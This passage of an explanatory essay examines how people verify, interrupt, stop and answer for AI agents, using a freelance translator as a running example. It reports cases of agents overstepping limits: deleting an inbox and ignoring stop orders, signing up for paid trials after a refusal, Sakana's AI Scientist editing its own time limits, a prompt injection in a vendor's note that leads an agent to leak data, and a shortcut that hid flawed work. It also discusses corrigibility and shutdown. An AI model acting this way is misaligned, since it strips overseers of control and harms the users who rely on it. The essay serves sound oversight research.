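
Many delegated tasks only partly work like this. The translator can quickly confirm that a flight leaves on Tuesday and costs €90, but she would have to repeat the search to confirm that it is the cheapest. Participants in the web-browsing study ran into this problem when they asked the agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts failed, usually because the agent had not scrolled to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible.

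Open-ended advice has no such test. If an agent recommends that the translator switch from patents to medical texts, she can check whether the argument is coherent, but that again means judging the process. Long-term plans can be tested, but the results come too late to help her decide. If she accepts low rates for three years to enter the medical market and her income falls, she cannot tell whether the plan was bad or a good plan failed because of a bad market, since she cannot repeat the three years.

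Checking also takes skill, which the translator may lose if she stops negotiating. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, so she might negotiate one contract in ten herself, even though she would probably get a slightly worse rate.

Their main proposal is "contract-first decomposition", where the contract is the agreement between whoever delegates a task and whoever performs it. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify precisely, the principal splits the task before delegating it, and keeps splitting until there is an available check for every part. Each part is assigned together with its check, which could be an automated test, a formal proof or a person's inspection.

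### A contract in six parts

Suppose the translator wants her agent to negotiate and sign a contract with the publisher for a 40,000-word technical manual. She cannot verify that the agent has followed the instruction "Get me a good contract", but she can verify most of the things that make a contract good.

| Part | Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 40,000 words at €0.12 comes to €4,800 | The translator, in seconds |
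| Deadline of 30 June | At 2,000 words a day she needs 20 free working days, not counting the half of June she promised to a regular client | The translator, with her calendar |
| The other party | The company register lists the person who signed | The translator or simple software |
| The text | The version she approved is identical to the copy the publisher sends her | Simple software |
| Liability | The clause caps what she could owe at the amount of the fee | A lawyer, or the translator with a model clause |
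| Whether to take the job | None | The translator decides |

Agreeing on the checks beforehand changes what the agent has to deliver. If it must quote the liability clause with its page number, she can compare the quotation with the publisher's copy. This would catch an agent that accepts standard terms without opening the attachment.

Checking each term separately can miss problems that arise from their combination. The fee and the deadline both pass, and a clause under which the publisher pays 60 days after delivery might pass too. Together they mean she spends 20 working days on a job that pays nothing until 29 August, which could be awkward if her tax is due in July.

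Tomašev and colleagues allow either the principal or a specialised agent to draw up the list. If the translator's agent splits the task, it also decides what she will check, and an exclusivity clause missing from the list may go unread. She could protect herself by using one list for every contract, preferably from a professional association. Nobody has yet tested the framework on contracts like hers, but it usefully separates the last row from the rest, so she can delegate the other five parts and focus on whether she wants to translate a technical manual at all.

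### Interpretation moves to the machine

The agent still chooses which contracts reach her. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) raises the same difficulty in the weapons debate. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper considers language-model agents that combine data from drones, radar, patrols and intercepted messages into one picture for a commander. It is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in battle management and decision support.

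Four features make such agents attractive, and Davidovic argues that each moves judgement from people to the machine.

- Initiative lets the agent decide what further evidence to collect and when to consult a human. Even if its code contains a rule about when to ask, a language model interprets the rule.
- Interpretation lets it make sense of conflicting reports, such as a drone feed showing four vehicles and a patrol's mention of "a small convoy".
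- Pursuit of goals lets it turn a broad order into smaller aims and reorder them as the situation changes, so it reworks what the commander intended.
- Memory lets it treat two situations differently that look identical to an observer. The observer cannot easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

The paper's minimum standard is that human judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of why an outcome occurred. Davidovic compares a commander who approves a strike on the basis of an agent's selection with a prosecutor who relies on a police officer. The officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. She charges an innocent man. She made the decision, but the main explanation for it is what the officer chose to show her.

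Davidovic accepts that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but argues that its changing sub-goals and memory put too much distance between that judgement and a particular strike. This also counts against Wood's view that people need only set the policy, at least for agents that reinterpret the policy as they go. Davidovic argues that no person could monitor so much processing in real time without another AI system to interpret it, and that the human who approves the strike is judging a picture the agent has already assembled. Davidovic's shorter summary of the argument adds that diplomats drafted the rolling text with more deterministic systems in mind.

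Principals have always relied on people who filter information for them, so the comparison with the prosecutor is a little too strong. An executive whose assistant passes on five letters out of fifty still exercises judgement. The prosecutor's problem was that the officer left out something decisive and she had no way of noticing. If a principal says beforehand what must always reach her, and can check what was left out, her judgement still explains a good deal of the outcome.

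By that test the translator is better off than the commander. If four publishers write and her agent shows her two of the offers, she can find the others in her inbox. A commander with hundreds of sensors and a few minutes cannot do anything similar. But the translator's advantage would mostly disappear if she received 400 offers a week, many of them from other people's agents.

Davidovic thinks a ban on such military agents would be unrealistic. The paper instead recommends that governments stop treating a nominal human sign-off as a safeguard, test agents together with the people who use them, and require some controls that no language model interprets. A bank's limit on a payment card is one such control.

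### From reasons to results to certificates

As agents become more capable, principals will probably lose track of the agents' reasons before anything else. If an agent prefers one publisher because of patterns across ten thousand contracts, any explanation short enough for the translator to follow will leave out most of the reasons for that preference.

The translator can still check results for some time after that. She can multiply the word count by the rate just as easily when a brilliant negotiator obtained that rate, and a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that few people could have found. But people give more capable agents bigger tasks. If the agent reorganises her business across two countries to reduce her tax, she will see a lower bill but will not know whether the arrangement is lawful.

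Someone else then has to certify the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auditing agents, certified human experts or panels of adjudicators. They also suggest cryptographic proofs, which can show that a program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data. Another suggestion is a game in which several agents judge a result and those in the majority share a reward. These methods may leave out some of what the principal wants to know. A proof that a tax program ran correctly doesn't show that it was the right program, and agents built on the same few models may agree because they make the same mistake.

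When one agent hires another, Tomašev and colleagues want the first to check the second's work and pass the signed certificates up the chain. The translator would directly verify only her own agent's work and rely on the certificates for the rest. Davidovic similarly argues that people who supervise an overseeing agent judge whether that agent is performing as expected, not whether the underlying decision was right.

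A certifier can also accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small language model judge whether claims in agents' reports matched the logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66 and a human reader accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions about false claims from the model's verdicts.

To rely on a certificate, the translator has to know who issued it, who paid for it, and whether the certifier saw any evidence that did not come from her agent. She can do that, as people do when they buy a used car with an inspection report. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could become a luxury good if strong verification is expensive, and they want a minimum level of reliability for every user. Paying a lawyer €200 to check a contract makes sense when the contract is worth €4,800. On a €150 job, the fee would be more than she earns, so she would have to check the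 contract herself or trust her agent.

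## The ability to intervene, correct and stop

Checking a contract protects the translator only if she can still refuse it. If her agent signs at ten and she reads the terms at noon, she may be bound by them even if she understands them fully. Under the weapons drafts, people should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". "Timely" takes some work to define for an agent that acts many times an hour.

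### From noticing to an effect

A person can stop a machine only if several conditions are met. The translator has to notice what her agent is doing and judge that it is wrong. She needs the authority to overrule it, which she has over her own bank account but not over a client's file server. She has to act before the effect becomes irreversible, and her intervention has to change what the agent does.

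An agent may not stop when told to, or may find a way around a refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. For example, if the translator refuses to pay €90 for a dictionary, her agent might sign up for a free trial that turns into a paid subscription.

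The need to act in time can be stated as a condition:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until the effect is irreversible

All of these times run from the moment the agent acts. An instant bank transfer reaches the payee in about ten seconds. Suppose the translator sees the alert on her phone after 15 seconds, needs 30 seconds to recognise the invoice as a fake, and takes another ten to open the app and press stop. She presses stop after 55 seconds, 45 seconds after the money arrived. A better button would shorten only the last step, and even if that step took one second, she would need 46 seconds in total. These figures assume that her phone is in front of her. On a morning when she is translating a patent, she doesn't see the alert until lunch.

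A hold gives a person more time to intervene by delaying an action's effect. If a user's bank holds each of her agent's payments for 24 hours, she can read the list at lunch, think for five minutes and cancel the payment of a fake invoice. An undo period gives her time to reverse an action after it takes effect, as when a shop accepts returns for two weeks. That period can end early if somebody relies on the result. For example, once a publisher has turned away other translators, withdrawing from a translation contract does harm even if the contract allows it.

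Holds can make a user miss deadlines, since a publisher who wants an answer by noon won't wait 24 hours. A hold also relies on the user checking before it ends, so it matters what happens if she doesn't. If the payment then goes through, a user who spends two days in bed with flu is treated as having consented to everything the agent did. If the payment is cancelled instead, she is safe, but her real suppliers go unpaid.

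A hold is rarely possible with weapons. Singapore's objection is in effect that the inequality cannot be satisfied in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds. Most of a translator's business can wait a day, so she can often satisfy the inequality by slowing her agent down.

### The controls in current agents

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and the controls they offer. Many let the user write rules about when the agent must ask for approval. An approval request pauses the agent with no time limit, so the user cannot respond too late. The request also alerts her, but she still has to judge whether the agent should go ahead.

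Interruption lets the user pause the agent at any point, but she has to notice for herself that something is wrong. The system then has to either abort at once or finish the current step. Takeover puts her in charge of the browser or part of the task, which helps only if she can do the work and see how far the agent has got. Some agents have a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites such as banks. The survey compares this to the rule that Tesla drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, which they can follow without paying attention to the road.

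Rollback restores an earlier state. It suits files and calendar entries well, and emails not at all once somebody has read them.

How much a principal needs to be able to intervene, correct and stop an agent depends on her role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The examples here apply those levels to the publisher's contract.

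| Level | Principal's role | How the contract gets negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She negotiates, and the agent drafts a reply when she wants one |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit the agent's drafts or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent negotiates and consults her on fee and dates; she can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
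| 4 | Approver | The agent negotiates, and she accepts or refuses the result |
| 5 | Observer | The agent negotiates and signs, and she follows what it does |

At the lower levels she notices problems because she is working on the contract herself. At level 4 she sees what the agent presents to her, and at level 5 she has to notice problems without being prompted.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple task. This matters for control because a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. However, the provider usually chooses the level, and consulting the user takes up time she wanted the agent to save.

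### The attention budget

Suppose the translator's agent takes 300 actions a day and she reviews each for 20 seconds. That takes

300 × 20 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes.

Few people would spend 100 minutes a day supervising an assistant. Now suppose that software sends her only the 5% of actions that look most doubtful, and she gives each of them two minutes:

15 × 2 minutes = 30 minutes.

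She saves 70 minutes and looks at each doubtful action six times as long. But she can only stop a bad action that reaches her. If the routing software catches 80% of the bad actions and she recognises 60% of those, she stops

0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

of them, and slightly more than half go through. Perfect routing would raise the total only to 60%, while perfect review would raise it to 80%. At these figures she gains more from better review.

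As the agent improves, she will probably stop spending two minutes on each request, because so few will need refusing. If three of the 300 actions are bad, the software sends her 2.4 of them on an average day, so she should refuse about one request in six. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable and the software still sends her 15 requests a day, she should refuse only about one in 62, or one every four days.

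Checking an agent's work takes less time when the checks are well timed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a pattern in which people supervising agents confirm a step, diagnose an error, correct it and redo the work that depended on it. Checking only at the end can mean starting again, and checking every step is tedious, so the paper's model schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it to a single check at the end. The translator, for example, would rather learn of a wrong fee before her agent negotiates the deadline.

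### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic's engineers, says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

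The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

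An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943, raising the rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automated check, and the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. People may read more carefully when the files are theirs. But the decline over a session is hard to explain by indifference alone, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

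A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the permission request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a user who approves running setup.py approves whatever the script contains. The reports cover only accidents, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes well.

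People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, reports that this share passed 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop judging each action and instead step in when something looks wrong, which is a sensible use of limited attention provided that they notice the problems.

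Yan studied 113 people without a software background who supervised a personal agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions overstepped the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the oversteps. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven oversteps, but the participants blocked only 53.9% of them.

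A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 40% of the oversteps, the lowest share of the three groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, which weakens the comparison a little. All three groups said they felt highly in control.

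Not every approval in this study was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as an overstep because nobody had requested it, but many people would be glad of it. The approvals involving the lounge pass and the private messages are harder to defend on those grounds.

### Better requests

An approval request can make judging easier if it includes the relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user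 had forbidden the agent to send.

The researchers had 80 volunteers each make 12 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four displays. The first was a conventional request with a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, the third added the user's original instruction and a full log, and the fourth added a statement of what the action would cause, with links to the evidence.

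| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. Even with the best display, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. Reviewing 300 actions a day at 33 seconds each would take 166 minutes, so a display like this is practical only for the few actions that software refers to a person.

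Volunteers who know they are reviewing requests, half of which are bad, are also more alert than someone who hasn't seen a bad request for days. That probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Anthropic's testers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. The translator could then glance at "Delete 40 files; you can restore them for 30 days" and use more of her two minutes to think about "Send your unpublished translation to a new address".

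### One fly for the whole group

Reviewers often miss problems because nothing looks wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to compute each fly's averages, then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose values were within the accepted tolerance.

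The team had to go through the agent's steps to find that it had used one fly as a stand-in for all the others. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was right. Checking it against the known answer would not have revealed the shortcut, and someone with a stop button would have had no reason to press it.

Passi and Singh say that effective oversight needs adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it and timely intervention when it fails. They found that builders offer intervention, and sometimes control, much more readily than knowledge or observation, partly because adding a confirmation request is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

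One of the laboratory's researchers had an easier way to notice errors than reading logs. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two leg tips should show waves in opposite phase. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. But he showed the visitors that this check can also miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

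The translator could use similar cues. For example, she might compare the hours her agent has promised clients with the hours in her week, which takes ten seconds and would catch many bad contracts. She knows which numbers to compare because she has run the business herself.

### Out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more industrial machines do, the less their operators practise and the less they know about the current situation, so they are worst prepared when they have to take over.

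They also warn that careless approvals could teach later agents that the approved actions were fine, because developers train models on human feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position rather than report an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from older research on automation, studies of chatbots and programmers' accounts of their own work. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study. Evidence from Anthropic's testers now directly supports the argument that people lose vigilance within a session, but there is still little evidence that they lose skill over years of using agents.

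The proposed remedies include deliberate points of friction in the software, training, and rotating people so their attention recovers. Most of these suit an organisation, but a self-employed translator has nobody to rotate with, and providers mostly compete to minimise friction.

### When switches and rollbacks fail

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that traditional emergency tools will work for agents. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events requires somebody to specify those events in advance, and an agent may meet situations nobody specified. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. They add that Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

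The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A switch that the translator presses herself needs no list of triggers, but she has to notice the problem. Stopping can also do damage, whichever kind of switch is used. If her agent is moving her accounts to a new bookkeeping service and she stops it after it has closed the old one but before it has opened the new one, she is left with no accounts. Article 14 calls for a stop that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a task like this, someone has to design the sequence so that the agent opens the new service before closing the old one.

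Like a spending limit, an off switch has to be something the agent can't change. Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a program for automating research, had time limits on its experiments. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the run.

Policymakers and developers have mostly answered these doubts by grading approval according to risk. Singapore's governance framework for agents calls for human approval before high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches a limit the user has set. The agent can do everything else without approval, and can be given more freedom if it proves reliable. Interventions can be graded too. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing an agent down, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a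 kill switch.

This handles irreversibility well because it asks for the person's attention before an action that can't be undone and leaves reversible mistakes to rollback. But it depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan built software that assigned an agent's tools to categories such as spending or deleting, and simulated a rule of "never" for each category. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered and stopped 4% of those it did not. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult cases, so the error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

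Grading actions one at a time also misses harms that build up over several actions. In the auditor's case, copying rows into a file and sending a file to an approved address are each low-risk. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracked which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This kind of monitoring works only for rules that software can check, such as which data may be sent out.

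### Agents that accept being stopped

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the agent cooperates. AI safety researchers have worried for over a decade that a capable system might resist intervention, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if, among other things, it tolerates attempts to alter or stop it, does not deceive the people who might do so, and keeps its shutdown mechanism working.

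*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) expresses part of this idea mathematically. Its example is a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could influence whether a user wants to leave, and it could ignore a request to stop by opening a new window. In the paper's model, *H* = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the system has shut down, including any other agents it has set to work. *U* is how well things turn out for the human, with zero as a neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

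- Obedience: *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the agent certainly shuts down. The "do" means that the condition covers requests the human could make but never does. Without it, an agent that would ignore every request could pass merely because its principal never made one.
- Vigilance: whenever the human's information implies that letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it, the human requests shutdown. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
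- Caution: E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0. The expected result of shutting down is never worse than neutral.

Without caution, an obedient agent can still leave a vigilant principal worse off than if she had never used it. Suppose the translator's agent has reorganised her files so that only it can find anything. Letting it run will cost her €100, but stopping it would cost her €500. Because she is vigilant, she lets it run, so the agent never receives an order to stop and she loses €100.

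Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has non-negative expected value for the human. The proof sorts the situations in which the human might find herself by what she knows. Where continuing looks worse than stopping, vigilance means that she requests shutdown and obedience means that she gets it, so her result is that of stopping. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Overall she does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution says that this is at least neutral:

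E[*U*] ≥ E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0.

The proof requires the human to be vigilant with probability one, whereas Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command about one time in seven. The expected value in the definition also depends on how the agent actually behaves, now and later. If an agent reports that all is well whatever happens, a vigilant principal has to know this and ignore the report. Someone who always requests shutdown is also vigilant, but gets no use from the agent. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructability is a property of an agent paired with a particular human. The same software could be shutdown instructable for a suspicious accountant but not for the translator.

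They also define an alternative for cases where nobody can supervise constantly. A "shutdown aligned" agent stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not she requests it. This removes the burden of supervision, but the definition allows some strange agents. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she requests. It still counts as shutdown aligned because it has worked out what she values and stops when it should. The user isn't harmed by the agent running too long, but she doesn't control it.

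Designing an agent to meet such conditions is a separate problem. One method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down so that it has no reason to prevent it. But the agent then also has no reason to keep the shutdown switch working or to make sure the human is well informed. A second method makes the agent uncertain about what the human wants, so that an instruction to stop is useful evidence, but such an agent may ignore instructions from a person who often reasons badly. As of 2023, no existing method satisfied all of the 2015 criteria. Carey and Everitt propose another method, which requires designers to approximate vigilance and caution first.

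Companies have begun to write this behaviour into rules instead of deriving it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses agents that take "no" as a reason to try another route. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

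A model that followed such a code would satisfy obedience, or nearly satisfy it. Vigilance also depends on the principal, so a rule for the model cannot guarantee it.

### Knowing when to press the button

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules on oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. It also recommends that people practise without the system, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Practice suits pilots because they can fly the aircraft, know what a normal approach looks like, and are alarmed when one looks wrong.

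A much more capable agent may do things that its principal never could. Suppose the translator's agent turns down two regular clients, cancels her most expensive software and spends €3,000 on a training course, all in one week. These could be steps in an excellent plan to move her into medical translation or the start of a disaster, and she could not tell which. Stopping a good plan halfway might leave her worse off than never starting it. The agent would still stop as soon as she pressed her button, but she would not know whether to press it.

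If 98 of the agent's last 100 plans turned out well and she could not tell beforehand which two would fail, her best policy is never to press the stop button, unless those two cost her more than the other 98 brought in. In that case she should not have let the agent make such plans at all, and she can set that limit without understanding any of them. She can also decide in advance to stop the agent for reasons that don't require understanding its plan, such as a balance below €5,000 or a complaint from a client. Those rules would catch a plan that fails early and visibly, but one that fails slowly would reach her as a series of reasonable requests, which she would probably approve.

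## Tracing responsibility to a person

Some of an agent's bad decisions will get past the limits, the checks and the stop button, and somebody has to answer for them. The December draft on weapons says this cannot be the machine, but it says less about what tracing an act to a person requires. People use that phrase to mean three different things.

### Records, costs and blame

An act may be traceable because a record shows which agent did it and for whom, because the law assigns liability for it, or because a person knew enough to deserve blame for it. The last is closest to what the tracing condition requires.

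Legal liability, blame and a record of what happened can each exist without the others. If a courier firm's van dents a parked car, the firm must pay even if nobody can find out which driver was at the wheel. A product manager who releases an update knowing that it makes agents overpay deserves blame, even if no log records what he knew and the terms of service exclude any claim. A log can show that the translator's agent deleted a client's glossary at 10:42, even if nobody expected it to and no rule determines who should pay.

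Keeping records is the easiest part of tracing responsibility to a person. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that developers can make AI agents log their own activity in detail, which human agents rarely do. He also discusses proposals for identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. Engineers are drafting standards that would tie an agent's identity to the permissions somebody gave it. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) welcome this work but warn that, as actions pass through chains of agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice".

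A record can also describe an act accurately but misidentify who ordered it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a case in which an outsider obtained administrator access from an agent just by using a false display name. The agent's log would presumably show the instruction as coming from its owner.

### The responsibility gap

The argument that sometimes nobody deserves the blame comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). With ordinary machines, Matthias argued, the maker hands control to the user through the operating manual, and responsibility goes with it. Someone who burns down his house through normal use of a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. For example, when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, the signal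 takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what they will do. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, and its maker could neither predict nor prevent the wait. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face this responsibility gap.

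In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns behaves in ways they did not program, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but cannot be held responsible themselves. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in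 it.

### Answering for the decision to use it

An obvious reply is that whoever chose to switch the machine on is responsible for what it does, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he chose to drink. Armies reason this way about artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss their target, and is responsible for the people those shells kill.

Sparrow accepts that an officer can be held responsible for using a weapon that is merely imprecise. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer would be answering for decisions that were not his. People who rely on human subordinates do not control every choice either, yet they still answer for choosing them badly or supervising them carelessly. So letting a machine choose does not by itself clear a person of responsibility.

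The reply works when the person could have expected that kind of harm. The translator does not know which contracts her agent will misjudge, but she knows it will misjudge some. Matthias's lift is a weaker example than he supposed, because anyone who installs a lift that learns by trial and error can expect some people to wait too long.

Tracing works badly when nobody foresaw even the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose a translator's agent wins her a job by falsely telling a publisher that a rival is under investigation for fraud, and nothing in the agent's history or the provider's warnings suggested that it might. She did connect the agent to her mail account, but she can hardly have accepted a risk that had not occurred to anybody. The drunk driver has no such excuse, because the dangers of drunk driving are well known. Once newspapers had reported the false accusation, the next user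 would not have that excuse either. Gaps of this sort close as people learn what agents do, unless agents keep behaving in new ways.

Somebody could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write such a "blank check" for military robots. An army would then always have someone to hold to account, and a general who had signed would have good reason to be careful. But he might have to answer for things he could not have foreseen. A private user accepts similar responsibility, with much less thought, if the provider's terms make her responsible for everything her agent does.

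In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener denies that there is a gap. He starts with the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would be callous to shrug off the accident as bad luck. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. In Kiener's view, people must answer in this way for any harm they cause if they had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything the duty required.

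Many people meet that condition when an automated lorry hits someone, including the software engineers, testers, designers of the driver's display and the user. Kiener therefore calls this an abundance of responsibility, which is hard to manage in practice. He is probably right that all of them would owe the victim's family an answer. But Sparrow asked who could fairly be punished, and even on Kiener's account, someone who shows that they took proper care escapes blame.

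### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built and managed it.

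Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made the mistake, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

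Elish thinks the pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position. The highly automated airliner crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. She expects more such cases with self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Approval requests can put a principal in the same position. If the translator approves a message that reads "Accept the publisher's terms?", the log will record her consent, even if the message left out the only term that mattered. Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through about six times in seven. A provider that adds an approval step can therefore expect people to approve many mistakes, with their consent on record. The translator is also more exposed financially than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose employer bore the loss of the reactor.

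### The penalty clause

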